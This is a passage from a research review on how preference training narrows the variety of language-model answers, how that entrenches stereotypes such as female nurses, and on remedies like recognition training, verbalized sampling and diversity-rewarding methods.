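The small differences also make sense because members of the same group disagreed with each other. Their agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Dierking and colleagues showed that training on one side of a value conflict can make that side dominant, but the ratings of women and men don't form two opposing sides.

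How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more. Compared with the untrained models, using every rating separately lowered toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings lowered it by 0.229, and using only the majority's rating lowered it by 0.158. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information which majority voting discards. But averaging did almost as well as using every rating separately, even though it also reduces each answer to a single score. Minority ratings still affect an average, so the advantage may come from counting everyone's rating rather than from preserving the disagreement.

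These results don't show that more diverse feedback produces more diverse answers. The researchers generated answers at a temperature of 0 and scored how toxic or emotionally aware they were, so they measured which way the answers tended, not how much they varied. They also didn't train any models on the ratings of stereotypical bias.

### Several views in one answer

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that a single answer can contain several views. A model that gives the same answer every time, which this report has so far counted as a loss of variety, can therefore still present more than one view. Suppose a base model answers a disputed question with "yes" 50 times and "no" 50 times, while an assistant explains both positions all 100 times. The chance that two answers differ in stance falls from 0.50 to 0, but someone who asks once sees two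 positions instead of one.

The terms "distributional pluralism" and "Overton pluralism" come from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer about as often as a given population does. It has Overton pluralism if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers in a single response. The second term is named after the Overton window, the range of positions that a society regards as acceptable.

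Lake and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial questions, with five answers to each. GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model answered "both" much more often and was more consistent from one sample to the next. Its answers averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model.

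Researchers compared a base model's answers with a chat model's on 50 open-ended questions, mostly requests for information or advice, looking for content that only the base model gave. This content was mostly unhelpful, such as text that didn't address the question. They concluded that much of the apparent loss of diversity comes from filtering out bad answers and combining the good ones.

This is a strong objection to inferring from similar answers alone that views have disappeared. It plausibly explains part of the 78% fall in embedding distance that Karouzos and colleagues found on questions about values. It also shows a limit of multiple-choice surveys, which don't let a model explain that people disagree.

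The evidence for the reply is narrower. GPT-4, itself a post-trained model, classified which content was helpful, so the disappearance of a minority view it labeled unhelpful would not have counted as a loss. The base model was also the only reference point, so the comparison can't detect views missing from both versions. Lake and colleagues acknowledge this, and they explicitly exclude survey questions about identity, where other researchers had found the clearest losses.

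The label "both" also reveals little about which views an answer contains. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two measures:

coverage = views found both in the answer and among people ÷ all views found among people,

validity = views found both in the answer and among people ÷ all views in the answer.

If people hold four views, and an answer presents two of them plus one that nobody holds, coverage is 50% (two of four) and validity is 67% (two of three). The result depends on whose views make up the reference set. An answer could cover most of what men think about a question and little of what women think, so the paper suggests using separate sets for different groups. Some newer tests start from real opinions. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), PluralEval groups opinions from public discussions and checks which ones a model's answer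 expresses.

An answer that covers every view can still stereotype the people who hold each one. It might present support for higher military spending fairly but attribute it only to conservatives, an association that Liu and colleagues found models default to. Some tasks also can't include several views at once. An essay on abortion can set out four positions, but a story about one nurse usually has to make the nurse a man or a woman. If a model writes a woman every time, making the stories longer won't add any male nurses.

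## Whether suppressed perspectives can be restored

If an assistant makes every nurse a woman by default but writes a male nurse on request, a user can correct the pattern by adding one word. The narrow default still does harm, because people who don't think to ask never see the alternatives. Losing steerability is worse, because then even users who ask can't correct the default. Rios-Sialer saw a mild case of this when Claude 3.5 Haiku turned a nurse introduced with "his partner" into a woman.

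### Training towards one side of a value

Dierking and colleagues tested whether post-training narrows only a model's default answers or also the range of answers it can be steered to give. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students checked them. Each question offers two reasonable actions, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open, which express opposite ends of a cultural value. The six values come from Geert Hofstede's research on differences between countries: respect for hierarchy, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, competitiveness, long-term thinking and indulgence.

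For each of the six values, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, for a total of 12 copies. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1. They tested the models on questions not used in training, which included every question about work and family.

A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching action both times when it was told to follow one end of the value and then the other. It counted as recognised only if the model also identified which action expressed each end. Llama-3.1 also answered in its own words, and another model rated those answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained or requested side. The last column of the table shows results after recognition training, a later repair.

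| Llama-3.1, average of 12 copies | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows instructions towards both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Written answers, default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Written answers, when steered | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

SFT moved the default to the trained side early in the first pass through the data, even where the starting model had leaned the other way. Steerability took longer to disappear. Llama-3.1 still followed both instructions on 27% of questions after 48 updates, but on only 0.7% after 1,314.

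The loss was much smaller in written answers. When told to argue for the side that training opposed, the final models scored 5.12, down from 6.28 but still above the balanced score of 4. So a model that almost never picked that side's action from a list could still argue for it. The written results are more relevant to stereotypes in stories and essays.

DPO gives the clearest evidence that a model with a narrow default can still be steered. GPT-4.1 mini's default moved almost completely to the trained side at every value of β, the setting that controls how closely the model is held to its starting version. Steerability stayed above 80% with a β of 0.5 but fell below 25% with a β of 20.

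The RLHF results are less consistent. With a β of 5 or 10, the model's default mostly stayed on the side the starting model already favoured, and from 50 upwards the model chose the rewarded side on 86% to 96% of questions. Dierking and colleagues conclude that models are less steerable after more training pressure, but in written answers the loss of steerability increased with the length of training rather than with β. Copies trained with a β of 10 ended at 4.31 when steered, and those trained with a β of 1,000 ended at 5.38. At a β of 10, about 31% of the written answers were malformed, so part of the loss may be general damage to the model.

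### When the raters disagree

In the runs described so far, every preference label favoured the same side. Dierking and colleagues repeated the RLHF runs after flipping the labels on 25% or 45% of the training questions. With a β of 1,000, the default reached 92% with no labels flipped, 93% with 25% flipped and 70% with 45% flipped.

The reward models explain the difference. With 25% flipped, they still scored the majority's side higher on nearly every question. With 45% flipped, they did so on only about two-thirds of new questions, and the rewards typically differed by 0.01 or less. But with a β of 1,000, a difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. The language model therefore seems to have followed the reward model's preferences almost exactly, even though they were weak and often wrong.

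This set-up probably understates how far a narrow majority can shift the model's default. Each question had a single label, so the disagreement was between questions. If 55% of raters preferred the same side on every question, a well-trained reward model would consistently score that side higher, and strong pressure could push the default well past 70%.

### Teaching a model to recognise the other side

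A model can fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which answer the instruction calls for, or because it can tell but gives its usual answer anyway. In most of the steering failures, the model also failed to recognize which answer was called for. Dierking and colleagues therefore gave the narrowed Llama-3.1 copies further training solely in identifying which action matched a described value. None of these examples told a model to adopt a value, yet steerability rose from 0.9% to 95%, while the models' default answers stayed on the side favored by their earlier training for 90% of questions.

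So a developer could restore the ability without giving up the default. The method resembles the race-awareness training that made Llama 3 8B less likely to pair "black" with negative words, since both teach a model to recognize a distinction it had stopped using. However, the recognition prompts closely resembled the steering prompts, so part of the improvement may have come from the models learning to handle that kind of prompt. The repair was also uneven, because the default fell to 35% in one copy and only 21% of written answers were valid in another.

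A second experiment weakens the evidence for a link between recognition and steering. The researchers replaced the cultural values with Pew survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans had opposing majorities. Before training, the model gave the liberal answer to 82% of the questions. SFT towards one group raised recognition from 13% to 33% but lowered steerability from 46% to 31%. Recognition training then raised both to about 65%, so it helped again, but a failure to recognise answers can't explain the earlier fall in steerability, because recognition rose at the same time.

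These experiments isolate one cause, but they don't closely resemble real post-training. Real post-training combines many aims, while each copy here learned one side of one value from a few hundred multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 mini was also already a finished assistant, and each configuration ran only once. Dierking and colleagues say they don't mean to describe deployed models. They cite work by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues in which released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models. However, Liu, Diab and Fried found that RLHF versions of Llama 2 followed requests for unusual opinions better than SFT versions did. Ordinary post-training may therefore improve instruction-following enough to outweigh the loss, at least for some requests.

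### Steering towards a caricature

A model can respond to an instruction and still misrepresent the people it names. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* proposes measuring steering against answers from real members of a group:

improvement = distance of the default from the group − distance of the steered answers from the group.

Suppose 60% of a religious group supports a policy, and a model's answers support it 90% of the time by default. When the model is told to answer as a member of the group, its answers never support the policy, which reflects a stereotype of the group. The answers have shifted by 90 points, but their distance from the group's actual level of support has grown from 30 points to 60, so the improvement is −30.

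The Pew experiment can't detect this kind of error because it kept only questions on which more than 65% of each group took the same side, and treated that side as the group's answer. A model that always gave the majority answer would count as perfectly steerable, even though nearly 35% of the group could disagree. A better test would ask the model for the full range of a group's answers, including minority views among liberals and conservatives.

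### Setting target shares

Restoring steerability leaves the default as it is. To change the default, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which a developer decides how often each perspective should appear. Training then maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model − (1/η) × KL divergence from the target shares,

where a smaller η pulls harder towards the target. In theory, this changes only how often each perspective appears. Among answers that express the same perspective, ordinary reward training still decides which ones are likely.

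With two perspectives that each earn a constant reward, the solution is

odds = (starting odds)^(η/(β+η)) × (target odds)^(β/(β+η)) × exp(βη/(β+η) × difference in reward).

If the earlier model, which makes 70% of its nurses women, earned one point more for stories about female nurses, ordinary reward training with a β of 5 would raise that share to 99.7%. With a target of half women and half men, the share would be 72.6% at an η of 1 and 52.9% at an η of 0.1. Raising β further wouldn't bring back the collapse, because the share can't rise above 73.1% while η stays at 1.

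One language model identifies which prompts concern the chosen value, and another places each answer on the seven-point scale. Dierking and colleagues tried this twice with a small Llama 3 model, rewarding one side of one value while setting target shares for a second value. In the first run, the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97% of default answers, while the divergence from the target on the second value fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, the rewarded side rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. They didn't test whether the resulting models were easier to steer.

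To save on sampling, the researchers match the target across all relevant prompts together. This shortcut would be a serious flaw if a developer used the method against stereotypes, because a model could meet a target of equal numbers of men and women by making every nurse a woman and every engineer a man. The researchers accept the shortcut for values, arguing that users need to see each view somewhere across many questions, not every time someone repeats the same question. For occupations, the target would have to apply to each job separately.

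A developer also has to choose the shares. For nurses, they could use the actual workforce, an even split or users' preferences, and each choice favours a different idea of fairness. Workforce shares differ between countries and may reflect past discrimination. An even split may suit fiction but mislead someone who asks for a realistic picture of a hospital. Dierking and colleagues leave the choice of targets to future work, but both of their own targets gave no weight to neutral answers, so training discouraged the balanced replies that Lake and colleagues count as a form of pluralism. Developers who set such shares should at least publish them, because users can't infer them from a single answer.

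### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest remedy needs no training. In verbalized sampling, a user asks for several responses at once, such as five stories about a bear with a probability for each, instead of requesting one story five times. Zhang and colleagues trace the narrowing of outputs, known as mode collapse, to raters' preference for typical text. They argue that a narrowed model gives the most likely response to any prompt, so a request for one story produces a stock story, while a request for a set with probabilities produces a set that resembles the mix the model learned in pretraining.

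In tests with ordinary prompts, a story beginning "Without a goodbye" was usually about a woman called Elara leaving her partner. Verbalized sampling produced stories about an email from a friend, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing at work. Poems by the Tulu 3 70B base model had an embedding distance of 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the distance fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, but with verbalized sampling it stayed at about 30% throughout post-training. Prompting could therefore recover a good part of the lost variety, whereas raising the temperature often produces nonsense before it produces new ideas.

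It is less clear that the probabilities in verbalized sampling matter. Human raters scored the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 with ordinary prompts, 2.93 when the prompt asked for a plain list and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. For stories, the plain list hardly helped, while verbalized sampling raised the score from 2.74 to 3.06. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did no better than a prompt asking for all the answers at once, and sometimes did worse. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* concludes that simple changes to prompts or sampling were not enough to undo the narrowing in book reviews and computer code.

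The main experiments on verbalized sampling don't test for stereotypes. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, the probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. If the method worked as well for nurses, it might only bring the share of women back from 97% to the base model's 70%.

### Giving raters a wider choice

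Preference training can't teach a model to favour an answer that raters never see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about a loss. Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, the raters' choices can't show which raters would have preferred a religious one.

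In a survey, 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between replies that expressed different values. The values varied along two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from "survival" values, such as economic security, to self-expression. In every country, people's preferences were spread widely across both scales. The English replies of 21 language models were almost all secular and self-expressive, and covered only 41% of people's preferences.

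When the researchers sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, at least one was traditional in 15% of cases and at least one was survival-oriented in 30%. When they asked for four replies that "represent diverse values" in a single request, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. Models learned any of the four values more easily when trained on the more varied sets, whether by SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. Varied sets from one model worked better than ordinary samples from all 21 models. The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries.

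Zhang, Milli and colleagues conclude that models have learned about other values but don't express them by default. This conclusion is more hopeful than the recognition failures in the narrowed Llama models, perhaps because ordinary assistants have had less one-sided training. But the paper's experiments measured whether training could move a model towards a chosen value. If that value was traditional, a model that always gave traditional replies would count as a success. Some of the survey's prompts contrasted progressive and traditional gender roles, but the main analysis leaves them out and doesn't score stereotypes. Because a model writes the candidate replies, the traditional ones may be an outsider's caricature of religious people, and raters can only choose among the versions they see.

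### Rewarding variety during training

A developer can also change what training rewards. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, point out that the KL penalty does two jobs at once. It keeps the model's answers likely under the starting model, and it rewards entropy, or spreading probability over many answers. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own weight. If a is the weight on entropy, b the weight on staying close to the starting model, and p the share of raters who prefer an answer to its alternative, the solution is

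P(answer) ∝ P_start(answer)^(b/a) × p^(1/a).

Ordinary preference training sets a equal to b, often at about 0.1. If two answers start out equally likely and 80% of raters prefer one of them, training raises the odds of that answer to 4^10 to 1, so the model gives it 99.9999% of the time. If a is 1, the model gives it 80% of the time, which matches the raters.

In tests with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, this method gave a better balance of variety and quality than raising the temperature after ordinary DPO. Quality still fell as *a* increased, so Slocum and colleagues recommend a middle setting, which limits the benefit where raters clearly lean one way. In one of their examples, with *a* = 0.2, the formula still gives the answer that 80% of raters prefer 99.9% of the time. Most of the extra variety probably comes from details where raters have no strong preference.

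The closest measurement of a stereotype comes from 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor. The DPO model kept repeating the same name, such as "Dr. Amelia", and the same sex, and the new method made both more varied. But because the test covered only one occupation, it doesn't show whether doctors became more or less male relative to nurses. If 80% of raters prefer stories about female nurses, even a model trained to match those preferences in perfect proportion would make about 80% of the nurses in its stories women.

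*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that directly rewards differences between answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a classifier groups those that mean nearly the same thing. DARLING then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. Suppose two of four jokes make the same pun and each scores 0.9 for quality. Each differs from two of the other three jokes, so its reward falls to 0.6. A joke with a quality of 0.7 that differs from all three others keeps its full score and earns more. Because the scores are multiplied, a worthless answer gains nothing from being unusual.

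The table compares DARLING with ordinary reinforcement learning on two Llama assistants. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. The last column counts answers with different meanings on a separate test of variety.

| Model | Training | Win rate | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
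| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Quality and variety rose together, which is strong evidence that answers can improve without becoming more uniform. When someone asked where to shop for a leather wallet, the original 70B model's four answers were all Amazon, while the DARLING version's were Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy. Both models were already assistants at the start, so the figures don't show how much of a base model's variety returned.

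Li and colleagues don't report stereotype scores for these models, and a classifier that compares whole answers may well miss that every nurse in them is a woman. Most newer work, too, aims at other goals. *PRISM* (2026), for example, trains models to vary their answers on demand so that they explore more solutions in mathematics and programming.

### An experiment that would settle more

The main experiments on these remedies don't restore variety in a model and then compare its stereotypes across social groups. The study of race-awareness training in Llama 3 did measure stereotypes, but it didn't try to restore variety.

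A direct test could train several copies of one published SFT model, such as Olmo 3's, on the same preference pairs. Some copies would be trained with ordinary DPO and others with Soft Preference Learning at different entropy weights, with repeated runs to measure chance variation. A second set of models would need to vary the SFT stage too. Each model would write a few hundred stories about each of many occupations, and researchers would record the share of women in each occupation, the variety of plots and the quality of the writing. They would also give each model explicit and implicit tests of stereotypes and prompt it to portray people whose views are unusual for their group.

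The most informative result would be the gap between occupations in the share of characters who are women. Suppose the base model writes 70% of nurses and 20% of engineers as women. Sharpening these probabilities by raising them to the fourth power and renormalizing gives 97% and 0.4%, which widens the gap from 50 points to about 96. If sharpening entrenches the stereotype, restoring variety should bring the gap back towards 50 points, but no lower. If the gap stays the same while the plots become more varied, the loss of variety was a separate problem from the stereotype. If the models start agreeing with sexist statements again, some of the uniformity was protecting users.
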